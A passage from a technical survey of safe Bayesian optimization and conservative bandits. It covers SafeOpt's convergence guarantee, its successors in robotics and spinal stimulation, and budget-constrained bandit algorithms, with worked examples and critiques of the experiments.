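The convergence guarantee needs a realistic target, because the best input in D may be impossible to reach safely. Since noisy tests never reveal f exactly, Sui and colleagues ask which inputs an optimizer could certify if it knew f to within ε at every input it had already certified. One step of this process turns a set S into

R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x′ ∈ D : f(x) − ε − L·d(x,x′) ≥ h for some x ∈ S}.

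Repeating the step from S₀ until it adds no new points gives the reachable set, R̄_ε(S₀). The reachable optimum, f*_ε, is the highest value of f on that set.

The theorem assumes that L is a valid Lipschitz constant, that all seed inputs are safe, that the noise is bounded and averages zero, and that f is not too complex for the kernel. With a suitable β_t, both of the following then hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

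- f(x_t) ≥ h for the input x_t tested in every round t;
- f(x̂_t) ≥ f*_ε − ε in every round from t* onwards, where x̂_t is the certified input with the highest lower bound.

The number of rounds t* is the smallest that satisfies

t*/(β²·γ) ≥ C·(|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1)/ε², with C = 8/log(1 + 1/σ₀²),

where β and γ take their values at round t*, and |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of inputs that could be reached if f were known exactly.

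That number appears because SafeOpt runs in stages. During a stage the safe set stays the same, and testing the most uncertain useful input shrinks the widths. Once they fall below ε, either the safe set grows and a new stage begins, or it already contains the whole reachable set. Each expansion adds at least one input, so there are at most |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1 stages.

The information gain γ_t limits how long the stages can take. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, define it as the largest reduction in uncertainty about f that any t measurements could bring:

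γ_t = max ½·log det(I + K_A/σ₀²),

where the maximum is over all choices A of t inputs and K_A contains their kernel values. Information has diminishing returns. With a noise variance of 0.01, the first test of an input provides 2.3 units of information, while 100 tests of the same input provide only 4.6 in total. Tests of different inputs also overlap if the kernel treats those inputs as similar. For the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, Srinivas and colleagues show that γ_t grows no faster than (log t)^(d+1), up to a constant factor.

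t* is finite because γ_t grows slowly. If every measurement gave as much new information as the first, γ_t would grow in proportion to t and the left side of the condition would never get large enough. With a smooth kernel, little uncertainty remains after relatively few measurements, so later ones add little to γ_t.

### How wide the intervals must be

The safety proof depends on every interval containing the true value, so β_t has to be large enough to ensure this. How large depends on the RKHS norm of f, which measures how complex f is relative to the kernel. The norm grows with the size of f and with how abruptly f changes. For example, under the squared exponential kernel, a function that falls from 3 to −3 has a norm of at least 4.6 if the fall takes two length scales, and at least 12.4 if it takes half a length scale.

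SafeOpt originally used a multiplier from Srinivas and colleagues:

β_t = √(2B² + 300·γ_t·log³(t/δ)),

where B is an upper bound on the RKHS norm. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, prove that a much smaller one is enough:

β_t = B + R·√(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + log(1/δ))).

The first part of this formula, B, covers the error that would remain even without noise, because the GP has a limited number of measurements and its estimate is pulled towards zero where it has few. A more complex function can differ more from that estimate. The second part covers the error from noise, whose size is measured by R. The formula allows, for example, noise that always stays between −R and R. The information gain γ_{t−1} appears because a model that can learn more from its data can also fit noise in more ways. The last term, log(1/δ), grows as the allowed chance of failure, δ, gets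 smaller.

The newer multiplier is far smaller in practice. With B = 2, R = 1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the newer formula gives 2 + √(2 × 14) ≈ 7.3, while the older one gives about 1,150 in round 100. A function with a norm of at most 2 has values between −2 and 2 under this kernel, so an interval of 1,150σ on each side gives no information until σ is tiny. If the noise variance is 1 and γ stays at 10, about 50 tests of one input narrow the newer interval to one unit on each side, whereas the older interval would need more than a million.

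Even with the newer multiplier, the same numbers give a t* of about 500,000 tests for 20 reachable inputs and ε = 0.5. The theorem is therefore useful mainly as proof that SafeOpt will eventually find the reachable optimum, and is a poor guide to how many tests a clinic would need.

### What δ covers

In this theorem, the randomness comes from the noise. The function f is fixed, as Fiedler, Menn and colleagues emphasize in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). Berkenkamp and colleagues add that an adversary could choose f, as long as the norm of f stays within the bound.

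SafeOpt can make an unsafe choice only if some interval misses the true value, and β_t is large enough to keep the chance of that below δ for all inputs over the entire run. With δ = 0.05, at least 95 percent of runs contain no unsafe test, however long they last. The theorem doesn't limit the number of unsafe tests in any other runs. In Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars experiment, by contrast, the allowed risk of getting stranded applied to each new plan rather than to the whole run.

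The failure probability δ also applies to each optimization run separately. A clinic that starts a new run for each of 100 patients, with δ = 0.05 each time, could expose up to five of them, on average, to an unsafe test. To keep the chance of harming anyone below 1 percent, it would have to set δ = 0.0001 for each patient. In the example above, this raises β only from 7.3 to 8.4, because β depends on the logarithm of 1/δ.

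Because extra confidence is so easy to get, most of the remaining danger is that the assumptions are wrong. δ is the chance of failure only if the seed inputs are safe and L, B and the noise bound are correct. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the true chance can be far higher.

### The reachable optimum

SafeOpt finds the best input it can reach through a chain of certified inputs, which may not be the best safe input. Suppose that comfort is 8 at 2 milliamps, falls to 4 at 5 milliamps and rises again to 9 at 8 milliamps. If SafeOpt starts at 2 milliamps, it will never try 8 milliamps, because every chain of small steps leads through settings that are too uncomfortable. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) notes that separate safe regions occur in robot control, so the quality of SafeOpt's solution depends strongly on where it starts.

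Safe settings can also form a gap. In the five-setting example, a comfort of 6 at 4 milliamps kept SafeOpt from certifying 5 milliamps, because a margin of 1 point cannot cover a possible drop of 1.5. If the clinic already knows a safe setting on the far side of a gap, it can add that setting to the seed set, and SafeOpt will explore outwards from both places.

Sui and colleagues argue that no algorithm could do better, since an optimizer that learns f only to within ε can never certify an input outside the reachable set. This is correct if the Lipschitz constant is all that connects one input to another, but SafeOpt also uses a GP, which can sometimes rule out a drop that the Lipschitz constant would allow. Sui and colleagues describe a variant that also certifies an input when its own lower confidence bound is at least h. This variant expands more aggressively and is still safe under the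 same assumptions, but its bound on the number of tests is worse because |D| replaces |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1. They add that in practice one can drop the Lipschitz constant and rely on the confidence intervals alone, as several later versions do.

No variant can learn about the far side of a gap without some reason to think it safe. This is a mild form of the Heaven or Hell problem. The patient in the example never gets the setting with a comfort of 9, but keeps one with a comfort of 8. The performance lost to this caution depends on the function, and the optimizer cannot measure that loss from its own tests.

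### The experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB and Safe-UCB on artificial functions, film ratings and spinal stimulation data.

The artificial test used 100 random functions drawn from a GP on a 50 by 50 grid. Each function was run from 100 different safe seeds, for 10,000 runs in total, with 100 tests per run. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely tested a point below the threshold, while GP-UCB did so in a number of tests. SafeOpt also came closer to the reachable optimum than Safe-UCB on average. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck because it ignored points at the edge of the safe set with values just above the threshold, much as it would ignore 4 milliamps in the example. GP-UCB could search beyond the safe region and ended with negative regret, which means it found values above the reachable optimum, so staying safe on these functions meant giving up better solutions.

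The film test used the MovieLens-100k dataset, which contains ratings from 1 to 5 by 943 people for 1,682 films. Sui and colleagues built the GP from the ratings of one group of users and tried to recommend films to others without suggesting any that they would rate below the overall average. Each algorithm made 300 recommendations, chosen from films the user had rated. One user's seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had given a 5. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which scored above the threshold. GP-UCB began with *Star Wars*, *Men in Black* and *A Close Shave*, but its fourth choice, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, scored below the threshold. Across users, GP-UCB made its first unsafe recommendation much sooner than the other two algorithms. When it was allowed to continue, it covered almost the whole reachable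 set, but its recommendations had a lower average rating.

The medical test used data from rats with spinal cord injuries. The dataset records how strongly each of 351 stimulations, using 126 electrode configurations, activated the lower-limb muscles. Four numbers represent the electrode locations in each configuration. The aim was to find the configuration with the strongest response while avoiding those with weak responses, since bad configurations are often painful and set back recovery. The results were similar. GP-UCB soon chose an unsafe configuration, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set.

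In all three tests, Safe-UCB was about as safe as SafeOpt because both use the same rule to certify inputs. SafeOpt's choice among expanders and maximizers mainly affects how much of the safe region it explores.

These experiments are good evidence that the method works when the model fits, but weaker evidence for the theorem's guarantee, because the optimizer had information that a new application would lack. In the artificial test, Sui and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constant from other functions drawn from the same GP. In the medical test, they fitted the kernel to existing experimental data, whereas a doctor treating the first patient would have to choose a kernel before seeing any responses.

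The experiments also seem to have used much narrower intervals than the theorem requires. Fiedler and colleagues infer from the paper's descriptions that the experiments used a heuristic β, and a rough calculation supports this. A random function drawn from a GP on a grid of 2,500 points typically has an RKHS norm of about √2500 = 50, so the theorem would require intervals of more than 50σ on each side. With intervals that wide, SafeOpt would be unlikely to get far from its seed in 100 tests.

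## SafeOpt's successors in robots, medicine and physics, from 2016

SafeOpt uses one function to measure both how well a setting works and whether it is safe. That suits a comfort score, but a drone can follow its route closely while it is about to lose control. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) first applied SafeOpt to controller tuning in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, using a small four-rotor drone. They treated a controller as safe if its performance stayed above a threshold, because an unstable drone usually scores badly over a long enough flight. They also dropped the Lipschitz constant, which engineers would have to guess, and relied on the confidence intervals alone.

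### A separate limit for each danger

SafeOpt-MC, the later version by Berkenkamp and colleagues, uses one function f for performance and a separate function gᵢ for each safety requirement. The robot measures every gᵢ on each trial, and the optimizer may try a setting only if the lower bounds of all the gᵢ at that setting are at least 0.

In one set of their flights, the drone had to move 1 metre sideways while the optimizer adjusted two numbers that determine how strongly the controller reacts to errors. The performance score penalized tracking errors and control effort, and it was also the only safety measure. Over 30 flights, the optimizer greatly improved a poor controller without trying any setting that scored below the safety threshold, although the search range included settings certain to cause a crash.

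The same approach led to a serious crash with another controller and a score based only on tracking error. The optimizer had certified as safe very aggressive settings, which follow the target closely but amplify measurement noise. Berkenkamp and colleagues then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's rotation, and the optimizer stayed within both limits.

The theorem covers only the quantities that the designers choose to measure, so the crash doesn't contradict it. As with costs in a CMDP, someone has to know beforehand which quantity indicates danger. SafeOpt-MC also needs a starting setting that meets every requirement, and its confidence intervals must be wider because they have to hold for several functions at once.

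In another experiment, the drone flew in a circle. After learning good settings at 1 metre per second, the optimizer used the similarity between speeds to find safe settings for speeds up to 1.8 metres per second. The guarantee for changing conditions assumes that at least one safe setting is known for every condition that arises. If none is known, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest that the algorithm can stop and ask an expert.

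The flights used confidence intervals with a constant multiplier of 2, smaller than the theory requires. If the GP is correct and a setting's lower bound lies exactly at the limit, the setting has a 2.3 percent chance of being unsafe. In thirty independent tests of such settings, the chance of at least one being unsafe is about even. Most tests have a larger margin, so the actual risk was probably lower, but the chance of at least one unsafe test still grows with the number of flights. Fiedler and colleagues later showed that such constants can be unsafe.

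### SafeMDP: safe, reachable and able to return

A drone can start each test flight from the same place, but a rover has to drive to its next measurement and be able to leave afterwards. SafeMDP, by Turchetta and colleagues, extends SafeOpt to this problem. It assumes that the result of each action is known and deterministic. The safety value g(s) of each state s is unknown, and the rover must stay in states where g(s) is at least h.

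Starting from a set S of safe states, SafeMDP uses three operators:

Safe(S) = S ∪ {s : g(s′) − ε − L·d(s,s′) ≥ h for some s′ in S},

Reach(S) = S ∪ {s : some action leads from a state in S to s},

Return(C, S) = S ∪ {s in C : some action leads from s to a state in S}.

Safe(S) is the set of points that SafeOpt's rule certifies as safe. Reach(S) adds to S the states one move away. Return(C, S) adds to S the states in C from which one move leads back to S, and repeating it adds every state with a longer route back through C. Setting C = Safe(S) restricts that route to certified states. The rover may visit a new state only if it belongs to all three sets.

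Suppose the safety threshold is 5 and the safety value changes by at most 1 per metre. The rover is at A, where the value is 8, so every state within 3 metres of A is safe, ignoring measurement error. The rover can drive from A to B and back. It can also drop from A to a ledge C, but the only way off C leads to D, which is 4 metres from A and therefore not certified as safe. D leads back to A and to E, and E leads back to A.

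| State | Distance from A | Safe | Reachable in one move | Certified way back | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 m | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C | 2 m | yes | yes | no | no |
| E | 3 m | yes | no | yes | no |

The rover would be safe at C, but it would have to stay there or risk D, so SafeMDP rejects C. It also rejects E, which the rover could reach only through D. That leaves B, so the rover goes there. If the value at B turns out to be at least 8.5, then the value at D, 3 metres away, is at least 5.5. SafeMDP then certifies the route from C through D to A, so the rover may drop to C.

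The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it could certify as safe with measurements accurate to ε. Unlike Moldovan and Abbeel's method, SafeMDP needs only a shortest-path search, but it assumes that the rover always reaches its intended state.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on real height data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into 1-metre squares. In 525 measurements, the simulated rover explored over 80 percent of the area it could safely reach and attempted no unsafe action. Without the return requirement, it soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety threshold, it drove across the edge of a crater and attempted an unsafe action.

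In these runs, Turchetta and colleagues also replaced the theorem's confidence width with a small constant, aiming for safety at each step rather than over the whole journey. The safety limit of 25 degrees left some margin, because the rover could climb 30. But they had to tune the GP to get both safety and good exploration, and a rover on its first trip could not use failed attempts for tuning.

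### StageOpt: expanding first, optimizing second

SafeOpt chooses its next test by comparing the widths of confidence intervals, which makes little sense when safety and performance have different units. If a clinic measures comfort out of ten and grip strength in newtons, SafeOpt treats an uncertainty of 20 newtons as larger than an uncertainty of 2 comfort points. Rescaling the measurements helps, but someone has to choose the scale.

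StageOpt, which Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, avoids the comparison by splitting the search into two stages. It tests only expanders until their safety values are known to within ε, then runs an ordinary optimizer such as GP-UCB inside the certified set. Both stages use SafeOpt's rule for certifying inputs, and the theory makes essentially the same assumptions. Separating the stages also lets a clinic ask only about comfort in the first stage, or ask patients which of two stimulations works better instead of asking for a score. But StageOpt may run many tests on safe settings that nobody would want to use.

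Sui and colleagues used StageOpt to help a patient with paralysis in all four limbs grip with a hand. StageOpt chose which pattern of the 32 electrodes on the patient's spinal cord to activate, and the researchers exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes. In 564 trials over 10 weeks, StageOpt chose no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns worked better than the physicians' best choice.

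This is encouraging evidence from a setting where mistakes can hurt the patient. However, if the trials were independent, zero failures in 564 would be compatible with a failure rate of about 0.5 percent. The trial's description omits the confidence multiplier, so the result does little to show whether the theoretical width is practical. The theory also assumes that the patient's responses stay the same, but rehabilitation is meant to change them.

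### GoOSE: expanding only where the goal needs it

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced GoOSE, which removes StageOpt's unnecessary tests. An ordinary optimizer proposes inputs without accounting for safety, and GoOSE allows a test if the proposed input is certified safe. If it is not, GoOSE tests safe inputs that could help certify either the proposed input or one on the way to it. GoOSE rejects the proposal if even the most favourable values consistent with the data could not lead to a certificate.

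If the clinic already knows that 5 milliamps cannot give a stronger grip than 2, StageOpt might still test 4 milliamps to find out whether 5 is safe. GoOSE would not, because the optimizer would not propose 5. If the optimizer proposes inputs across the whole range, GoOSE may have to explore nearly as much as its predecessors. Its worst-case bound on the number of safety tests is about the same as theirs.

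Turchetta and colleagues tested GoOSE on a simulated rover, using 64 pairs of starting points and goals at 16 sites on Mars. On average, GoOSE found a first safe path with 30 percent of the measurements that SafeMDP needed. With a rival method, SEO, the rover travelled far less while exploring, but SEO does not guarantee finding a path when one exists. All these simulations used a constant confidence width of 3, and the researchers fitted the GP beforehand to 1,000 noisy height measurements from each site. A real mission might get such measurements from satellite images.

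### GoSafe: crossing a gap with a backup controller

None of these algorithms can reach a safe region on the far side of an unsafe gap. GoSafe, by Baumann and colleagues, can do so for some robots because a bad controller usually takes time to cause harm. If a balancing robot starts to tip over, another controller may still catch it. The robot can therefore try an uncertified controller, as long as another controller can take over in time.

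GoSafe certifies pairs (a, x) to determine when to interrupt a trial. A pair is certified if controller a keeps the robot safe when it takes over in state x. The algorithm first runs SafeOpt from the usual starting state. It then tests certified controllers from other starting states to learn where they can still rescue the robot. Finally, it tries uncertified controllers and monitors the robot throughout. If the robot reaches the edge of the states from which a rescue is certified, a backup controller takes over. A trial that ends without a rescue adds a new safe controller, possibly in a region separate from the safe controllers already found, and SafeOpt can explore outwards from there.

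SafeOpt must predict the result of the whole trial, while GoSafe only has to ensure that the robot can still recover at each moment. This requires the robot to measure its state often enough to react in time, and its dynamics must not change too abruptly. The method would not help with a drug dose that a patient has already swallowed. GoSafe is guaranteed to find the best controller, to within ε and with probability 1 − δ, only if that controller never takes the robot to the edge of the recoverable states. Otherwise the backup may interrupt the best controller every time.

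Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm has to balance. GoSafe spent 20 trials exploring its initial safe region and 100 learning where backups work before searching elsewhere. It interrupted most trials in that search, but eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. GoSafe again used a small constant confidence width, and the pole never fell in several complete runs. An optimizer that tolerated failures found a similar controller after 28 trials and 10 falls in one run, and after 18 trials and 7 falls in another. The faster method may well be preferable for a pendulum that someone can set upright again.

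### Tuning many parameters

SafeOpt compares every candidate on a grid, and with ten values per parameter, six parameters give a million candidates. In *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019) instead run SafeOpt along one line at a time. They used this method, LineBO, to tune as many as 40 settings of SwissFEL, an X-ray laser driven by a particle accelerator. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) object that such line searches can need hundreds or thousands of trials, too many for most machines.

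SafeCtrlBO is meant for about 6 to 20 parameters and models each function as a sum of parts that each depend on only a few of them. If 10 parameters interact only in pairs, there are 45 two-parameter parts to learn, and the bound on information gain grows like 45·(log t)³ instead of (log t)¹¹. This works only if interactions among many parameters are weak. SafeCtrlBO also saves computing time by testing the most uncertain point at the edge of the safe set without checking whether it is an expander.

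Wang and colleagues used SafeCtrlBO to tune six parameters of an electric motor's controller. In five runs of 100 trials each, it found the best controller of any method they compared, but violated safety thresholds 39 times. Most violations meant only that the motor responded poorly, and none exceeded the control signal's hard limit, which protected the hardware. But the theoretical guarantee is the same for every threshold, so 39 violations suggest that the confidence intervals were too narrow or the model was wrong.

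For hundreds or thousands of parameters, Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024) accept a weaker guarantee in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*. Their algorithm, HdSafeBO, compresses the inputs into fewer dimensions while trying to preserve the distances between them, then searches near the best safe input found so far. It may try an input x if

μ(x) + β·σ(x) ≥ 0, with Φ(β) ≤ 1 − α,

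where 0 is the safety threshold, α is the required chance that a single test is safe and Φ(β) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below β. SafeOpt subtracts a multiple of σ, whereas HdSafeBO can add one. But β is positive only when α is below 0.5. For α = 0.3, β can be as high as 0.52, and the optimizer may try inputs that are more likely to be unsafe than safe. For α = 0.9, β has to be −1.28 or lower, which makes the rule pessimistic again.

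Even then, Wei and colleagues' guarantee is much weaker than SafeOpt's. It applies to each test separately, whereas SafeOpt's δ covers the entire run. If each of 100 independent tests is safe with probability 0.9, the chance that all are safe is about 1 in 40,000. Wei and colleagues also assume that the safety function is a random draw from the GP, while SafeOpt's theorem covers any fixed function whose RKHS norm is within the bound.

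They also bound the expected total violation, the sum of max(0, −g(x)) over all tests. For suitable kernels this total grows more slowly than the number of tests, so the average violation falls towards zero. Like a regret bound, this is useful when damage adds up gradually, but it doesn't rule out a single fatal test.

In simulations with 1,000 parameters, where only 40 combinations of them mattered, 81 percent of HdSafeBO's samples were safe, compared with 77 to 78 percent for competing methods. SafeOpt could not expand beyond its starting points. Wei and colleagues then used HdSafeBO to choose spinal stimulation for a patient with paralysed legs. Starting from 132 configurations based on clinical knowledge, they ran 504 more trials over a month and improved control of seven out of eight target muscles. Three configurations were unsafe, causing large leg movements but no pain or injury.

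The 0.6 percent rate is far better than an optimistic rule guarantees, probably in large part because clinicians had restricted the range of stimulation beforehand. Wei and colleagues warn that the algorithm could make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem. Its guarantee is too weak for tests that could cause permanent injury, though it is reasonable when an unsafe test means an unwanted kick.

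## Conservative bandits: exploring on a budget of losses, from 2016

If a bad trial can lose only a limited amount of reward, a learner can offset the loss with reward it has already earned. Researchers first worked out this idea for bandit problems, where the learner chooses an action, or arm, in each round and sees only that action's reward. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can never afford to fall more than 10 percent behind its usual revenue.

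The existing website is the safe baseline, with an average reward of μ₀ per round. After every round t, the learner must satisfy

μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t,

where μ(s) is the average reward of the arm it chose in round s, and α is the fraction of the baseline's reward that it may lose.

### Saving and spending

The left side minus the right side is the learner's budget. Each baseline round adds α·μ₀ to it, and a round with a poor arm reduces it. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per round, α is 0.1 and an untried arm could earn as little as 0. A baseline round then adds 0.05 to the budget and an exploratory round could remove 0.45, so the learner must play nine baseline rounds before its first exploratory one. After those ten rounds it has earned at least 4.5, which is 90 percent of the 5 the baseline would have earned.

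Conservative UCB, Wu and colleagues' algorithm, first picks the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, as an ordinary optimistic learner would. It then calculates a lower bound on the budget that would remain after trying that arm, and plays the baseline instead if that bound is negative. The nine-to-one ratio applies only at first, because the algorithm revalues past rounds as it learns. If it has tried an arm 50 times and the lower bound on the arm's mean reward rises from 0 to 0.5, the budget grows by 25. From then on, playing that arm adds to the budget.

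With K alternatives to the baseline and n rounds, the regret is at most of order

√(K·n) + K/(α·μ₀),

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the regret of an ordinary learner, and the second is the extra cost of the constraint. With four alternatives and a million rounds, the first term is 2,000 and the second only 80. A simpler method does all its saving at the start, until it could cover the worst regret an ordinary learner might have later. This multiplies the first term by 1/(α·μ₀), giving 40,000. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid an extra cost of order K/(α·μ₀) in the worst case, even if it has to meet the constraint only in the last round.

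The extra loss grows without limit as μ₀ approaches zero, because a learner can't save any reward by playing a baseline that earns nothing. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) also assumes that the baseline's reward has a positive lower bound. It extends the rule to linear bandits, where each action is a list of numbers x, such as the doses of several drugs, and its average reward is a weighted sum ⟨x, θ⟩ with unknown weights θ. One trial then gives information about many other actions. The extra loss of the paper's algorithm, CLUCB, does not grow with the number of rounds.

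### Losses too large to save for

Wu and colleagues assume that every arm has an average reward between 0 and 1. If an untried arm could instead earn −100, one trial could use up 100.45 of the loss budget, and the learner would have to play the baseline 2,009 times first. If losses are unbounded, no number of baseline plays builds a large enough budget, so the learner can never explore. Work on unbounded losses therefore needs another option, such as letting the learner abstain.

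The rule therefore limits how often a learner explores, but not how much harm a single trial can do. If −100 represents a patient's death, the rule permits one death after 2,009 ordinary treatments. It also assumes someone has assigned that death a value in the same units as the reward.

Another weakness is that the constraint uses each arm's average reward, not the rewards actually received. An arm that earns −100 once in a thousand trials and 0.7 otherwise has an average of about 0.6. By this rule it is better than the baseline, and a learner given the true average would play it forever. The theorem's assumption about noise excludes losses this extreme, so it in effect assumes that losses are limited.

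### Saving no more than necessary

Even when losses are small enough to budget for, the learner may save far more than it needs before exploring. In a simulation in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020), a learner that knew its budget exactly had almost the same regret as one with no constraint. Most of the regret added by the constraint came from loose lower bounds. A calculation with Wu and colleagues' simplest confidence interval shows how loose they can be. An arm that earns 0.6 on average needs about 100 trials before its lower bound rises above zero, and about 2,500 before it exceeds 0.45. This assumes four alternatives, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a 5 percent allowed chance of failure.

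Garcelon and colleagues estimate past earnings from the rewards the learner actually received, which often gives a tighter bound. When the most promising arm is too risky for the budget, their algorithm looks for another arm that the budget allows before returning to the baseline. They also consider a looser rule, under which a manager checks the total only every few days, so the learner can explore more and make up its losses before the next check. This rule is reasonable when the losses are revenue, but not when they are injuries.

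Building up a budget for exploration is harder when the baseline's average reward is uncertain. Suppose that average lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the learner is considering an action identical to the baseline. A test that compares the action's worst value with 90 percent of the baseline's best value gives 0.4 − 0.54 = −0.14, so it counts matching the baseline as a loss. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) avoids this by bounding the difference between the two directly. Since both have the same unknown average reward, the action leaves a surplus of at least 0.04, which is 10 percent of the lowest possible average.

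In Cheng's simulations with varied past data, this change reduced the share of rounds in which the learner fell back on the baseline from 88.2 to 19.4 percent. Revaluing past decisions reduced it further, to 0.5 percent. When all the past data came from the baseline, the first change reduced the share only from 94.1 to 91.8 percent, but revaluing still reduced it to 12.1 percent. The simulated rewards were linear, as the theory assumes, so these results don't show how well the method works when that assumption is wrong.

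Feedback can also come as preferences, as when users say which of two answers from a language model they like better. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) shows that CLUCB's safety test can then make regret grow in proportion to T. Comparisons reveal only differences in quality, so the learner may stay uncertain about the overall level forever and never build up enough budget to stop relying on the baseline. The paper instead scores each item by its probability of beating the best one available, which depends only on differences in quality.

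The fallback to the baseline also has to change, because the learner gains no information from comparing the baseline with itself. Deb and colleagues instead pair it with an informative item that might still be the best. In simulations of 10,000 rounds with α = 0.05, their algorithm's average cumulative score never fell below 99.1 percent of the baseline's, while an unconstrained learner's dropped to 83.9 percent, but their algorithm's regret was 39 percent higher. These runs used confidence intervals a twentieth as wide as the theorem requires, so they support the method more than the guarantee. The constraint also counts only the better item of each pair, which is acceptable if users can ignore a bad recommendation but not if seeing it does harm.

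### A limit on every action

A cumulative rule allows a learner that got good results with earlier patients to give the next one a very bad treatment. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) rules this out by requiring the average reward of every chosen action to stay above a limit b. The learner starts with a baseline action whose average reward is known to be at least b₀, which is higher than b.

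It explores by mixing a safe action with a random one:

new action = (1 − ρ)·(safe action) + ρ·(random action).

The mixture is safe if ρ is at most (b₀ − b)/(2·S·w), where S is an upper bound on the length of the vector θ and w is half the greatest distance between two possible actions. The reward changes by at most S per unit of distance, so the rewards of two actions differ by at most 2·S·w. This is the same calculation as SafeOpt's safe step, with S as the Lipschitz constant and b₀ − b as the margin.

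In Khezeli and Bitar's simulation, the baseline earns 2.24, the limit is 80 percent of that, and S and w are both 1. The gap between the baseline and the limit is 0.448, so the largest safe ρ is 0.448/2 = 0.224. If the actions were combinations of drugs, a patient would get 77.6 percent of each baseline dose plus 22.4 percent of each dose in the new combination. Giving the whole new combination to a random 22.4 percent of patients, as a mixed policy in a CMDP might, would earn the same average reward but expose those patients to the full risk.

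Small steps make learning slower. A step of 0.224 produces a difference in reward only 0.224 times as large as a step of 1, so with the same noise the learner needs about 20 times as many trials to measure it equally well. As it learns, it finds safe actions that are better than the baseline and explores around those instead. Its regret grows no faster than √T·log T. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) obtains similar regret while falling back on the baseline only about log T times, compared with √T times in Khezeli and Bitar's analysis.

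In 250 simulated runs, Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm never broke the limit, but CLUCB broke it early in learning, which its cumulative rule allows. The stricter algorithm had higher regret at first. Its guarantee applies to each round separately. Shrinking the allowed chance of failure fast enough from round to round can extend the guarantee to the whole run without changing the regret's rate of growth.

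Mixing works only if actions are divisible and their effects add up. A surgeon cannot perform 22 percent of an operation, and two drugs that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. The limit still applies to average effects, so it protects each patient from a treatment that is bad on average but not from a rare bad reaction to one that is good on average.

### When the best action lies on the limit

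*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies a different limit, on a quantity such as the load on a power line. This quantity depends on the same unknown weights as the reward, and the learner cannot observe it directly. The algorithm first tries random actions from a small set that is safe under any weights assumed possible. It then chooses optimistically, only among actions that are safe under all the weights still consistent with the data.

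Performance depends on the safety gap Δ, the margin between the best safe action and the limit. If Δ is positive and known, about log T random trials are enough to certify that the best action is safe. The limit then causes no further loss, and the regret grows like √T, as it would without a limit. If Δ is zero, the best action lies exactly on the limit, and the learner can never certify it from noisy data. It has to stay slightly inside the limit and loses a little reward every round.

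The learner loses up to about N during a first phase of N trials. Its remaining uncertainty is of order 1/√N, so it loses about T/√N more over the other rounds. The two losses are equal when N = T^(2/3), so the regret also grows like T^(2/3). Over a million rounds that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T, ignoring constants and logarithms.

A zero gap is not rare. In a linear problem with a convex set of actions, the gap is zero whenever the limit rules out an action better than any it allows, as when a higher dose works better but is too toxic.

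Later work shows that the slower rate came from the algorithm rather than the problem. Moradipari and colleagues describe a change to their algorithm that achieves √T·log T in this setting. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, prove a bound of order √T, up to logarithms, for a learner that also gets a noisy measurement of the limited quantity. The learner chooses a direction optimistically, such as a particular ratio of two drugs, then scales the dose down until it is certainly safe. Each trial near the limit helps it learn how far it can go in that direction, so the loss keeps shrinking instead of staying fixed after a first phase. The bound is proportional to 1/b, where b is now the margin of the zero dose.

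### Baselines in a world with states

Playing the baseline always adds to the budget in a bandit, but it may not in an MDP, because exploration can leave the agent in a state where even the baseline does badly. For example, a delivery robot that ends up in the basement while exploring earns no reward from its usual route until it gets back upstairs. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) gives the first analysis of the budget rule for MDPs.

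The agent compares the expected reward of all the policies it has used with what the baseline would have earned from the original starting state. Before using a new policy, it pessimistically estimates the reward over the whole period it may have to follow that policy. For each policy it has tried, it also subtracts an allowance for having started in a bad state. If the total would fall too low, it follows the baseline.

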